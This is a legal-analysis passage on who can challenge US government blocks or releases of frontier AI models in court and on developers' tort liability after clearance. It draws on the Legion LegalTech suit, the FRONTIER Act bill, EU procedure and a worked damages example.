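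Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), which lets courts set aside unlawful or arbitrary decisions. Plaintiffs suing under the APA must meet two more tests. Under the zone-of-interests test, which courts apply leniently, the plaintiff's interest must at least arguably be one that the relevant statute protects or regulates. The plaintiff must also challenge a final agency action, meaning that the agency has finished deciding and its decision has legal consequences.

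Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced in a public post that no military contractor could do business with Anthropic. The government argued that he couldn't have meant this literally because he had no power to order it. In its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the post was final anyway, since Hegseth had stated a definite position and demanded immediate compliance. Under the government's argument, an agency could avoid review by acting without any authority.

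By that standard, the letter Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic in June was plainly final, because it imposed a licence requirement immediately and threatened penalties. The request that OpenAI hold back GPT-5.6 is harder to challenge because OpenAI could legally have refused.

Finally, the dispute must last until the court rules. If officials withdraw an order before then, the case usually becomes moot, because the court has no order left to set aside.

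### Who could challenge a block?

| Plaintiff | Suing over a block | Suing over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Strong, because the order binds it | No reason to challenge its own release |
| Business customer | Good, if it was using the model | Weak, unless the model threatens its own systems |
| Foreign user | Clear injury, but few constitutional rights | Weak |
| Competitor | Usually no injury, because it gains customers | Lost sales are an injury, but a safety law may not protect them |
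| State | Good as a customer, poor on behalf of residents | Possible, if it can show costs of its own |
| Member of the public | Only if they used the model | Very weak |

Developers and customers can show injury most easily. A customer must also show that the government caused its loss, even though the developer cut off access. The Supreme Court made this easier in *Diamond Alternative Energy v. EPA* (2025). It let fuel producers challenge rules that applied only to carmakers, because the rules predictably reduced fuel sales.

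Customers would find it harder to sue over the government's request about GPT-5.6. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users complained that officials had pressed platforms to remove posts. The Supreme Court held that the users lacked standing, partly because the platforms had their own reasons for removing the posts. OpenAI already thought it might have to stagger GPT-5.6's release, so a customer would need evidence that the government's request changed its decision.

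A block can hurt foreign users just as badly. The June letter cut off the UK's AI Security Institute while it was evaluating the models, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). A foreign organisation can sue a US agency, but the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. That limit matters a great deal under export law, where constitutional claims are among the few that plaintiffs can still bring.

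A developer's competitors normally benefit when the government blocks its model. But a company might have a case if officials let its rivals use a model that it can't. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed only named organisations to use Mythos 5. A bank missing from his list could complain that officials had given its rivals an advantage.

A state whose agencies used the model could sue as a customer. It could not sue solely on behalf of its residents, because the Supreme Court has long barred such suits against the federal government. Lost tax revenue is usually too indirect to give a state standing. A subscriber who lost a service they had paid for would have standing, since even a small financial loss counts.

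### The Legion case

Legion LegalTech makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It is based in San Jose, but some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. On 23 June, eleven days after the shutdown, it filed *Legion LegalTech v. United States* in the federal court in Washington.

Legion said that it had lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and that the harm was irreparable and existential, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026). That description of the harm looks exaggerated, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days and Legion had recently managed without it. But standing requires only a concrete loss, and Legion had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The size of the harm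 mattered more for the preliminary injunction Legion also sought, because a judge grants one only to prevent irreparable harm.

The government could have disputed causation by arguing that Lutnick never told Anthropic to cut off American customers. Legion anticipated this and argued that Anthropic "took no independent action to restrict Legion's access", in a passage quoted in TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. Legion's argument is strongest for the Canadian developers, because the letter covered them directly. For its American staff, the argument depends on Anthropic's inability to check its users' nationality. Anthropic restored Fable 5 the day after Lutnick withdrew the controls, which suggests that the court could also have remedied the injury.

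Legion would probably have passed the zone-of-interests test too. Congress said in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that officials should use export controls only after considering their effect on the US economy, which arguably protects a business like Legion's.

Legion claimed that the government had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act and the emergency economic powers statute and had violated the APA. It also argued that no export classification covered access to a hosted model. It asked the court to vacate Lutnick's order and to block enforcement while the case continued. Legion named Lutnick among the defendants, which was useful because courts sometimes let plaintiffs sue an official who has exceeded his powers even when the government is immune.

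On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that a licence was "no longer required", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Legion then dropped the suit, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court answered that question. The case was a week old when the controls ended, and the government normally has 60 days to respond to a complaint.

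Anthropic did not join the suit and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter. Lutnick withdrew the controls after 18 days, so negotiating may well have been the sensible choice. But a developer that must deal with the same officials over its next model has a reason not to sue, and its customers have weaker claims.

### Most ordinary claims fail under export law

Under 50 U.S.C. 4821, the APA's provisions on judicial review do not apply to functions that officials exercise under the 2018 Act. Congress had used the same approach in an earlier export statute. ACUS, a federal body that studies administrative procedure, described licensing decisions under that statute as "final and unreviewable".

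Anthropic therefore could not have relied on the APA to argue that Lutnick's letter was arbitrary, that he had given no reasons or that his evidence was weak. These are ordinary arguments against an agency, and Anthropic won with similar ones in California when it challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk.

Even when a statute rules out ordinary judicial review, a plaintiff can still argue that an official acted *ultra vires*, meaning beyond the powers Congress gave him, or violated the Constitution. In *Webster v. Doe* (1988), a man whom the CIA had dismissed could pursue constitutional claims despite such a statute. Lawfare argued that both kinds of claim also avoid the limit on review in the Pentagon's supply-chain statute, because a limit on reviewing actions "under" a statute does not protect actions outside it.

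*Ultra vires* claims are hard to win. In *Changji Esquel Textile v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese company that US officials had put on an export blacklist over alleged forced labour argued that the 2018 Act did not permit listings for human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, said the company had to show that its listing violated a "clear and mandatory" limit in the statute, and found that it probably could not. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared such claims to a Hail Mary pass, a long throw in American football that rarely works.

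Legion would therefore have had to show more than that using a hosted model is probably not an export, because the court might have agreed and still found the law too unclear to stop Lutnick. A better argument would have been that officials skipped the interagency process required by one of the powers he cited, since Congress set that specific step. But the government could have defended the letter under another power that lacks the requirement.

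The developer has stronger constitutional claims than its users. Anthropic could have argued that the government gave it no fair chance to respond before taking its product off the market. Legion would have struggled to make the same argument because of *O'Bannon v. Town Court Nursing Center* (1980). In that case, officials withdrew a nursing home's right to public funding, and many residents faced having to move. The Supreme Court held that the residents had no constitutional right to a hearing because the government had acted against the home and affected them only indirectly. Legion could still have claimed a First Amendment right to receive the model's answers, but its Canadian engineers in Canada probably could not.

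The emergency economic powers statute has no equivalent of section 4821. If the government used that statute to restrict a model, a court could review whether the decision was arbitrary. Officials who want to avoid that review therefore have a reason to choose export law, even where it fits the problem poorly.

### Can a short block escape review?

If Legion had kept its case going after 30 June, the government would have asked the judge to dismiss it as moot, and Legion could have relied on two exceptions to mootness.

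The first applies when a defendant voluntarily stops what it was doing. The defendant must then show that it is not reasonably likely to start again. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the government had removed a man from the No Fly List and said it would not put him back based on the information it currently had. The Supreme Court unanimously let his case continue because the government had not ruled out doing the same thing again for the same reasons. Lutnick gave no lasting assurance either, but he cited a new evaluation and Anthropic's added commitments, so the government could argue that the facts had changed and that this dispute would not recur.

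The other exception covers disputes that are "capable of repetition, yet evading review". The challenged action must end too quickly for a court to decide the case fully, and the same plaintiff must reasonably expect to face it again. An 18-day restriction is easily short enough, since the Supreme Court treated two years as too short to complete a case, including appeals, in *Kingdomware Technologies v. United States* (2016).

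Recurrence is harder to prove. Arthur Rothrock, Legion's chief executive, asked who was to say the government couldn't do the same to "another company, like OpenAI", according to Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic's Fable*. That shows why the public might want a ruling, but the exception depends on whether Legion itself would lose access again. Legion could answer that it depends on the most capable models and employs foreign developers, so a similar letter to any of its suppliers would hurt it. The official who runs export controls said in July that his bureau had "tools at our disposal", which would help Legion's case. The government would call the prediction speculative, because it had sent only one such letter.

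Anthropic would have had the better claim, because it releases new models every few months and officials had said that anything as capable as Mythos would need to go through the administration. The exception might therefore have kept a lawsuit by Anthropic from being dismissed, but the company did not file one.

Even then, the court could only have declared the old order unlawful or stopped officials from repeating it, neither of which would have recovered the weeks Legion had lost.

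### Review under the FRONTIER Act bill

The July bill in the US House of Representatives would replace these uncertain routes with one set of rules. The Commerce Secretary could block a model with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, but no court could review, suspend or set aside that order until the Secretary issued a final one.

A developer facing a restriction like June's may wait until day 31 for a decision, even if it asks for a hearing on day 1. If the Secretary lifts the order on day 18, ordinary review never begins. The result would differ only if the Secretary decided early and issued a final order before day 18, which the developer does not control.

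The exception for disputes that evade review would not solve this problem, because it applies only to cases that a court had power to hear before they became moot. Under the bill, no court would have power to review a provisional order. If the order lapsed on day 45 without a final order, no court could ever decide whether the Secretary had enough evidence for it.

The bill preserves claims that its emergency section, or the Secretary's structure or authority under the Act, violates the Constitution. This covers challenges to the law itself. It less clearly covers challenges to a single order, such as a claim that 90 minutes' notice was unfair or that the Secretary was punishing a developer for its politics. Courts usually require very clear language before concluding that Congress has barred constitutional claims, so a judge might well allow such a challenge, but Congress could settle the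 question by adding a sentence to the bill.

After a final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible. Any appeal must be filed within 30 days of judgment. On the slowest timetable, the final order comes on day 44. If the developer sues the next day, the court must set a schedule by day 55.

The order stays in force during the lawsuit unless the court decides otherwise. A judge can normally pause a government decision after finding that the plaintiff will probably win and would suffer irreparable harm. The bill lets the court pause a final order only if it determines that the order is arbitrary, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. Read literally, this would prevent the judge from pausing an order before deciding whether it is lawful.

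That standard is deferential. The judge would ask whether the Secretary had considered the evidence and given a rational explanation, but would not independently decide how dangerous the model is. Since the Secretary needs only "adequate evidence" at the hearing, a developer could show that officials were probably wrong and still lose. The developer also could not ignore the order and raise its objections later, because the bill stops courts from re-examining a final order when the government sues to enforce it.

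There is a good argument for delaying review, because a judge who lifts an order on day 2 could let a developer publish weights that nobody can recall. But the bill could protect against that without excluding courts for up to 45 days. Congress could let a judge review a provisional order within a week, keep the order in force in the meantime and allow the judge to lift it only if the Secretary had no reasonable basis for issuing it.

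The bill would give developers one significant right, to sue at once if officials used any other law to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill had been law in June, Anthropic could have used this right to challenge Lutnick's letter without first getting past section 4821, though it would still have had to prove his real reason. A developer is less likely to be able to use the right against a provisional order issued without proper notice, because the bar on reviewing those orders is so broad.

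The right belongs only to the developer that officials have targeted, so Legion could not have used it. Customers might still challenge a final order under the APA. The government would cite *Block v. Community Nutrition Institute* (1984), in which the Supreme Court held that consumers could not challenge rules on milk prices because Congress had set up a review process for milk handlers. The bill likewise gives hearings only to developers. A customer would reply that reading an open-ended provision on lawsuits to include those who lose access is a much smaller step.

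### Why can the public rarely challenge a release?

A person who wants to stop a dangerous release first needs a government decision to challenge. Current law provides none, because American developers decide for themselves whether to release a model. The FRONTIER Act bill would not help much, because a Secretary who left a model alone would merely have declined to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death-row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's refusal to enforce the law. The MONITOR Act would require approval, which would at least produce a decision that someone could challenge in court.

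The plaintiff would then need standing, and three Supreme Court decisions show how difficult that would be.

In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged a surveillance law because they feared that officials would intercept their calls with people abroad. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that they lacked standing because the harm had to be "certainly impending" and theirs depended on a chain of guesses about whom officials would target and what a special court would allow. The plaintiffs had also spent money to protect their conversations, but the Court said that people cannot create standing by paying to avoid a harm that is not impending.

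A plaintiff challenging a model release would usually have to rely on a similar chain of events, in which someone with bad intentions gets access to the model, defeats its safeguards, receives help they could not have found elsewhere and carries out an attack that hurts that plaintiff. Each step might be plausible, but the plaintiff would have to predict what an unidentified criminal would do.

In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), environmental groups argued that they had so many members that some would surely visit forests affected by the rules they were challenging. The Supreme Court rejected this statistical argument five to four and required the groups to identify a specific member who faced a specific harm. By this reasoning, an AI safety group with a million members could not sue on the ground that an attack would probably hurt some of them.

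The closest precedent is *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), because it concerned a regulator that had made a product easier to get. Doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax the conditions on the drug mifepristone. They did not prescribe it, but they said they might have to treat women who suffered complications. The Court unanimously held that this was too speculative to give them standing, and that a medical association could not gain standing by spending money to oppose the drug. It said that even if nobody else had standing to challenge the decisions, that was not a reason to let the doctors sue.

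The best counter-argument comes from the D.C. Circuit. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), it allowed a challenge to a rule that would slightly thin the ozone layer, although one estimate put each person's added lifetime risk of non-fatal skin cancer at about 1 in 200,000. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster that injures one million of 340 million Americans. An average person's risk is:

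0.01 × 1,000,000 / 340,000,000 = about 1 in 34,000

That is almost six times the skin cancer risk. But scientists could calculate the effect of a chemical on the ozone layer, whereas the 1% is an assumption. *Summers*, which came later, also makes judges warier of arguments based on probability.

A plaintiff with a more specific risk has a better chance. For example, government tests might show that a model can break into a brand of control system that a water company uses and can't replace for six months. The company could point to its own exposure and the money it must spend now. The Supreme Court has sometimes accepted a "substantial risk" of harm, and the company might meet that standard. The government would reply that no attacker has yet targeted the company.

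Lawsuits over publishing model weights face an extra difficulty because the harm looks most speculative before publication, when a court could still prevent it. After publication, the danger may be easier to prove, but a judge can't recall the weights, so there may be no useful remedy.

A competitor avoids some of these problems because it loses sales as soon as a rival's model goes on the market, but it may fail the zone-of-interests test. In *Hazardous Waste Treatment Council v. EPA* (1988), companies that sold advanced waste treatment sought stricter environmental rules that would have brought them business. The D.C. Circuit held that Congress had not written the law to protect their profits. Judges have good reason to be cautious, since a leading laboratory could otherwise use safety lawsuits to delay its rivals' models.

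### Could Congress let more people sue?

Many environmental statutes contain a citizen-suit clause, which lets anyone sue over a violation, but the person suing must still have an injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the credit files of 8,185 people wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists or criminals. Congress had given all of them a right to sue, but the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 whose files TransUnion had sent to outside businesses had standing for that error. A clause that let "any person" challenge the clearance of an AI model would therefore help the water company but not an ordinary citizen without an injury.

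Congress could try paying private plaintiffs a share of any penalty. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. Stevens* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a person suing for fraud against the government had standing because Congress had in effect given them part of the government's claim. This approach might work against a developer that lied to obtain clearance. It fits poorly where officials knew the facts and made a bad decision, and some justices doubt that such suits are constitutional.

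State attorneys general have more resources and answer to voters. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court let a state challenge the federal government's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases because rising seas were eroding its coastline. A state could similarly argue that a model's release threatens its own hospitals or computer networks. But in *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court refused to let two states challenge federal immigration priorities despite the costs to them, and it warned against relying on indirect effects. The House bill would let state attorneys general sue developers that break certain duties, for example by publishing a false report, but this would not help a state challenge a Secretary who fails to act on an accurate one.

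Procedural rights are more promising. If Congress required officials to consult operators of critical infrastructure before clearing a model, an operator left out of the process could sue without proving that consultation would have changed the result. *Lujan* allows this for people who have a concrete interest at stake, such as those who live beside a planned dam. *Summers* confirms that a procedural right is not enough without such an interest.

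A legal right to information could allow more people to sue. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters had standing because the government's decision denied them information they said the law required a political group to disclose. Congress could require officials to publish the reasons and test results behind each clearance, with sensitive parts removed, and people could sue to get them. Protect Democracy is already using the Freedom of Information Act in this way to seek the White House's testing framework. Such a suit can expose a bad decision but can't overturn it.

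Congress could also fund a public advocate to argue against approving models. Many American states have an office that represents consumers when electricity companies ask to raise prices. The advocate could have technical staff, security clearances and the right to appeal to an independent board inside the agency. The constitutional rules on standing bind federal courts, not agencies, so Congress could let the advocate appeal to the board without showing an injury.

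If the board rejected the appeal, the advocate would struggle to challenge that decision in court. In *Consumer Watchdog v. Wisconsin Alumni Research Foundation* (2014), a campaign group had used its statutory right to challenge a stem cell patent before the Patent Office. When it lost, a federal appeals court refused to hear its case because the patent had not injured it. A federal advocate would face the same problem, and judges are also reluctant to settle disputes between two parts of the executive branch. The board's decision would therefore often be final, and its members would need protection from dismissal by the officials whose clearances they review. Even so, an advocate who can see the full test results before release would probably stop more mistakes than a citizen-suit clause that few citizens could use.

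### What if the evidence is classified?

A developer may reach court and still not learn why officials blocked its model if the evidence is classified. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the president had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a US Navy site. The D.C. Circuit held that the company had a right to see and respond to the unclassified evidence, but no right to see the classified evidence. The same court applied this approach in August 2026 to Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. Officials must normally disclose the unclassified material before they act, unless they can show a specific need for urgency.

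In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, a chance to respond before the government acted could have corrected a mistake. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the government's entire rationale was in a four-page memo, in which an official wrote that Anthropic might disable or alter its model during a military operation. Anthropic explained in court that it had no access to its models once the Pentagon had deployed them, and the government stopped defending the point. Anthropic had first learned of the memo's reasoning through the lawsuit.

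The court also rejected the claim of urgency, partly because the Pentagon controlled when it would deploy any new model. The government would have had a better argument in June, when Fable 5 was already in public use and any delay could have exposed someone to an attack. That risk might have justified acting before a full hearing, but not withholding the reasons afterwards.

Courts may also defer to the government on national security. In September a divided D.C. Circuit panel ruled that the Pentagon was justified in excluding Anthropic's models, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports that Anthropic asked the court to reconsider. The proposed FRONTIER Act would send every challenge to an emergency order to the district court in Washington, which must follow D.C. Circuit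 precedent.

At the hearing stage, the bill would require the Secretary to show the developer "all information" behind an order. The clause has no exception for classified material, although the bill allows a classified annex when the Secretary reports to Congress. If officials blocked a model because of the National Security Agency's secret cyber tests, they would probably argue that Congress did not mean to give those tests to developer employees without security clearances. Congress should specify who may see such tests.

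In *Al Haramain v. Treasury*, a 2012 case about a charity suspected of links to terrorism, a federal appeals court said that the government could have provided an unclassified summary of the classified evidence or let a lawyer with a security clearance see it. For an AI model, a summary such as "the model completed a dangerous cyber task" would be too vague for an engineer to answer. A cleared lawyer would see the details but might not understand them, so the developer needs a cleared technical expert who can check whether the test was sound. The judge can also read the evidence in private, but then nobody is there to point out its flaws.

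### How would EU courts differ?

Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, a company has two months to ask the EU's General Court to annul a decision addressed to it. If the European Commission used the AI Act to make a developer withdraw a model, the developer could sue immediately, whereas under the FRONTIER Act bill it would have to wait for a second order. Only binding acts can be challenged, and the Commission might argue that its measure was formally a "request", but the court would probably treat it as binding because a developer that refuses can be fined. Suing would not suspend the withdrawal, though the court's president can suspend it in urgent cases.

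Customers would find it harder to bring a challenge in the EU than in the United States. Unless the Commission addressed its decision to them, they must show that it concerns them directly and individually. Under *Plaumann v. Commission* (1963), they must have some characteristic that sets them apart from everyone else. Plaumann imported clementines, and the court held that a decision on import duty did not concern the company individually because anyone could go into that business. Anyone can subscribe to an AI model too, so a European equivalent of Legion would probably fail. It might do better if it had already signed contracts that depended on the model. Greek cotton exporters won on that basis in *Piraiki-Patraiki v. Commission* (1985), though the Commission had a duty in that case to consider the effects on them.

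EU member states can challenge a decision in court without showing that it harmed them. Ireland, for example, could challenge the withdrawal of a model solely because it thought the Commission had exceeded its powers.

EU judges can be more demanding about secret evidence. In *Commission v. Kadi* (2013), a case about a man on a terrorism sanctions list, the EU's highest court held that authorities may keep evidence from the person affected for security reasons. But if they won't show it to the judges either, the judges must decide without it. EU judges would therefore be unlikely to uphold a block based only on an unsupported assertion that a model was dangerous.

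Members of the public would have no better chance of challenging a release in the EU than in the United States. The Commission does not approve models, so there is no approval for a court to annul. People can sue the Commission for failing to act only if the measure it should have adopted would have concerned them directly and individually. In *Carvalho v. Parliament and Council* (2021), families from several countries argued that EU climate targets were too weak and that climate change affected each of them differently. The court held that being affected differently did not make them individually concerned.

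The EU already lets environmental groups get around this rule by asking the Commission to review certain decisions and suing if it refuses. The German group TestBioTech did this after the Commission authorised a genetically modified soybean. The General Court upheld the authorisation in 2016, but it did address the group's scientific objections, which an American court might never have considered. The procedure covers environmental law, so EU legislators would have to extend it before a safety group could use it over an AI model. Legislators would also have to give the group a decision to challenge, for example by requiring the Commission to respond when the AI Act's scientific panel warns it about a model.

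## Is a developer still liable after its model has been cleared?

A developer is usually still liable after its model has been cleared. In American law, government approval of a product is normally evidence that its maker took care, and it ends the maker's liability only if federal or state law says so. Congress has passed no such law for AI, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act gives developers no immunity. Almost no one can sue to block a release, so for most victims the only remedy is damages afterwards.

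Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House adviser David Sacks argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules, according to Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*. But Eastland reports that few precedents settle who pays when an AI agent causes damage.

### Three routes to damages

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to act as a reasonable developer would, and so caused the loss. Nobody has settled what reasonable care means for a frontier model, so each side would rely on experts and on what other laboratories do. Many states also bar negligence claims for purely financial losses by people who have no contract with the developer. A bank that lost only a day's trading in an attack might therefore recover nothing, even if a factory owner could sue over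 machinery wrecked by the same attacker.

Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product is liable even if it was careful. The claim works only if a model is a product, and *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) notes that courts have usually treated software as a service. In the Garcia case over a teenager's suicide, the judge treated the chatbot as a product because the family's claims concerned specific design features. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeals court could review the ruling. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in twelve cases that a San Francisco court is handling together, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). After Garcia, a victim would do better to sue over a model's safeguards than over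 a particular answer it gave.

To prove a design defect, the victim in many states must also show that a safer design was feasible. That is difficult for the model itself, because even its developer can't fully explain why it produces a given answer, but easier for the filters around it, which engineers design and can replace. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* adds that a system which keeps changing after launch has no fixed design to judge, and that developers, data providers, deployers and users may all share the blame.

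The third route is breach of a statutory duty. If a company breaks a safety statute, a court may treat the violation as negligence, provided the statute was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The frontier laws are a poor fit because they mostly require documents, and filing a document late is rarely the cause of an attack. California's SB 53 leaves enforcement to the state attorney general. The US House of Representatives bill likewise lets federal and state attorneys general sue developers but gives victims no right to sue. The bill would still help victims obtain evidence, because the largest developers would have to keep unredacted assessment reports for at least five years. The public couldn't get those reports through a freedom of information request, but a judge could order the developer to produce them.

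### When someone else misuses the model

A developer's obvious defence is that a criminal caused the harm. OpenAI is using it in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The defence is weaker if the company foresaw the danger. Seven families of victims of a Canadian school shooting allege that OpenAI decided not to tell the police about the gunman's violent conversations with ChatGPT (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*).

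Courts have said little so far about whether a chatbot caused a crime. Federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss a family's suit against OpenAI over a murder-suicide, but he decided only that it could run alongside a related state case (The Answer San Diego, *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). More rulings should follow, because state attorneys general filed eight complaints against OpenAI and private plaintiffs filed five in one week of October 2026 (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

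A pre-release review would help the developer's defense by suggesting that it took care, but would also weaken it by showing that the developer knew of the risks. A crime by someone else does not usually end a defendant's liability if the risk of that crime is the reason the defendant's conduct was careless, and a developer that had tested its model for help with cyberattacks could hardly argue that a cyberattack was unforeseeable.

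The victim must also prove that the attack would not have happened anyway. Anthropic argued in June that weaker models could produce the same exploit as Fable 5, and a developer could argue this to a jury. The developer of a hosted model may have logs of the help the attacker received, but there may be none if the attacker ran downloaded weights.

### Why the form of approval matters

Two Supreme Court cases on medical products reached opposite results. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), a balloon catheter burst inside a patient during heart surgery. The FDA had approved the device after its most demanding review, which takes about 1,200 hours on average. The statute on devices bars state requirements that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court held 8–1 that such requirements include the duties behind a damages claim. The patient's family could have sued only for conduct that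 also broke a federal rule.

In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician lost her forearm after a clinic injected an anti-nausea drug in a risky way. The FDA had approved the drug and its label. She still won her case against the manufacturer, by six votes to three, because the drug statute had no similar clause and the manufacturer could have strengthened its warning without waiting for permission.

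A developer's liability also depends on how closely the government examined the model. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court let a patient sue over a device that the FDA had cleared because it resembled an older one. The FDA spent about 20 hours on such reviews and checked for equivalence, not safety. A quick government test of an AI model would be closer to the review in *Lohr* than to the one in *Riegel*.

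Congress could also end damages claims by accident. In *PLIVA v. Mensing* (2011), the Supreme Court rejected claims against makers of generic drugs because federal law did not let them change their labels on their own. If an AI statute required approval for every change to a model's safeguards, a developer could argue that the law had prevented it from fixing the problem. Congress could avoid this by letting developers tighten safeguards immediately and notify the agency afterwards.

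### A $2 billion attack under four rules

Suppose an agency clears a model in March. In May a customer shows the developer a way around the model's cyber safeguards. A repair would cost $15 million, but the developer considers the flaw minor and leaves it. In July an attacker with no money uses the flaw to get material help from the model and wrecks machinery at several hundred factories, causing $2 billion in losses.

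A jury would put 60% of the blame on the attacker, 25% on the developer and 15% on the factories, which had ignored security updates. Some states would make the developer pay only its own share, $500 million. Others would let the factories collect the attacker's share from the developer too, for a total of $1.7 billion. The table uses the higher figure.

To see what incentive the developer had in May, suppose the flaw had a 4% chance of leading to this attack, and the factories would have a 50% chance of winning in court if clearance had no effect. Ignoring the flaw would then cost the developer, on average:

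0.04 × 0.50 × $1.7 billion = $34 million

Suppose also that clearance halves the factories' chances if it counts as evidence of care, and that a safe harbour with an exception for gross negligence cuts their chances to 10%.

| Effect of clearance | What the factories must prove | Who pays | Average cost to the developer of ignoring the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Negligence or a defect | The developer, up to $1.7 billion; the factories bear the rest | $34 million |
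| Evidence of reasonable care | The same, but the jury hears about the clearance | The same if the factories win; otherwise they bear it all | $17 million |
| Safe harbour | Gross negligence or worse | Usually the factories | $6.8 million |
| Full preemption | Conduct that also broke a federal rule | Almost always the factories | Close to zero |

The flaw costs society $80 million on average, so the developer ought to spend $15 million to repair it. Fear of a lawsuit gives it enough reason to do so under the first two rules, but not under the safe harbour or full preemption. The probabilities are invented, but the order of the rules would be the same with any plausible figures. How a state divides the blame can matter as much as clearance. If the developer owed only its own $500 million share, ignoring the flaw would cost it $10 million on average, less than the repair, even if clearance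 had no effect.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes liability as a direct financial reason to test before release. In the example, the developer learned of the flaw two months after the agency had finished, so it also needs a reason to act after release. Under all four rules, its reputation and the threat of a government order would also push it to act.

Treating clearance as evidence is the best of the four. A jury should know that independent experts examined a model, but it should also hear what the developer learned later. Texas has a version of this rule. It presumes that a manufacturer is not liable if the federal government approved its product before sale, but the victim can defeat the presumption by showing that the company withheld important information from the agency. Under full preemption, a company can face less liability for the same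 dishonesty. In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), the Supreme Court held that patients could not sue under state law over a company's alleged fraud on the FDA.

### Dean Ball's bargain

Dean Ball's 2025 paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* contains the best-known safe-harbour proposal, which builds on the idea of licensed private regulators. A developer could choose to join one of these regulators, which would set safety standards and audit the developer about once a year. In return, victims could not sue the developer over a customer's misuse of its models. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent conduct, or harm from a model that escaped during the developer's own testing.

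Ball compares developers to phone and electricity companies, which don't pay when a customer uses the service to commit fraud. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) accepts that, in principle, immunity also encourages firms to be open about their practices, since what they disclose is less likely to be used against them in a lawsuit. Ball doesn't oppose tort law in general, and a federal statute Ball drafted includes a finding in favour of preserving general state laws, including common law.

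The comparison with phone companies is unconvincing because a phone company carries whatever its customers say, while an AI model writes the attack code itself, and its developer can train it to refuse. Victims most need a defendant who can pay in misuse cases, because attackers rarely can. Ball would certify the company rather than each model, so a developer that releases a model every two months could get protection for several models that nobody outside the company had examined.

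The government might find it hard to punish a weak certifier. If it revoked the certifier's licence, every developer the certifier had certified would lose liability protection at once, and officials might hesitate to do that to a leading laboratory.

Ball suggests capping the protection at a fixed level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage, which would answer much of this criticism. Above that level, a court could either presume that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise, or give the developer no protection. The factories in the $2 billion example would then fall under one of the first two rows of the table.

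American law already includes stronger liability shields than the one Ball proposes. A 2005 federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers over crimes committed with their guns, and in *Smith & Wesson v. Mexico* (2025) the Supreme Court unanimously held that the statute barred a suit by the Mexican government. Unlike developers under Ball's proposal, gun makers don't have to meet a safety standard to get this protection. Michigan protected drug companies from most claims over FDA-approved drugs for more than 25 years, then repealed the law in 2023.

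### The bills of 2025 and 2026

Congress has considered bills that would widen or narrow developers' liability, but it has enacted none of those in the table.

| Measure | Effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| RISE Act (S. 2081) | Immunity for some errors when professionals use AI | Introduced June 2025 |
| AI LEAD Act (S. 2937) | Federal product liability claim | Introduced September 2025 |
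| TRUMP AMERICA AI Act | Duty of care to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
| Hawley–Murphy hacking bill | Civil and criminal liability for hacking by AI agents | Announced September 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Easier for third parties to sue | Draft, October 2026 |
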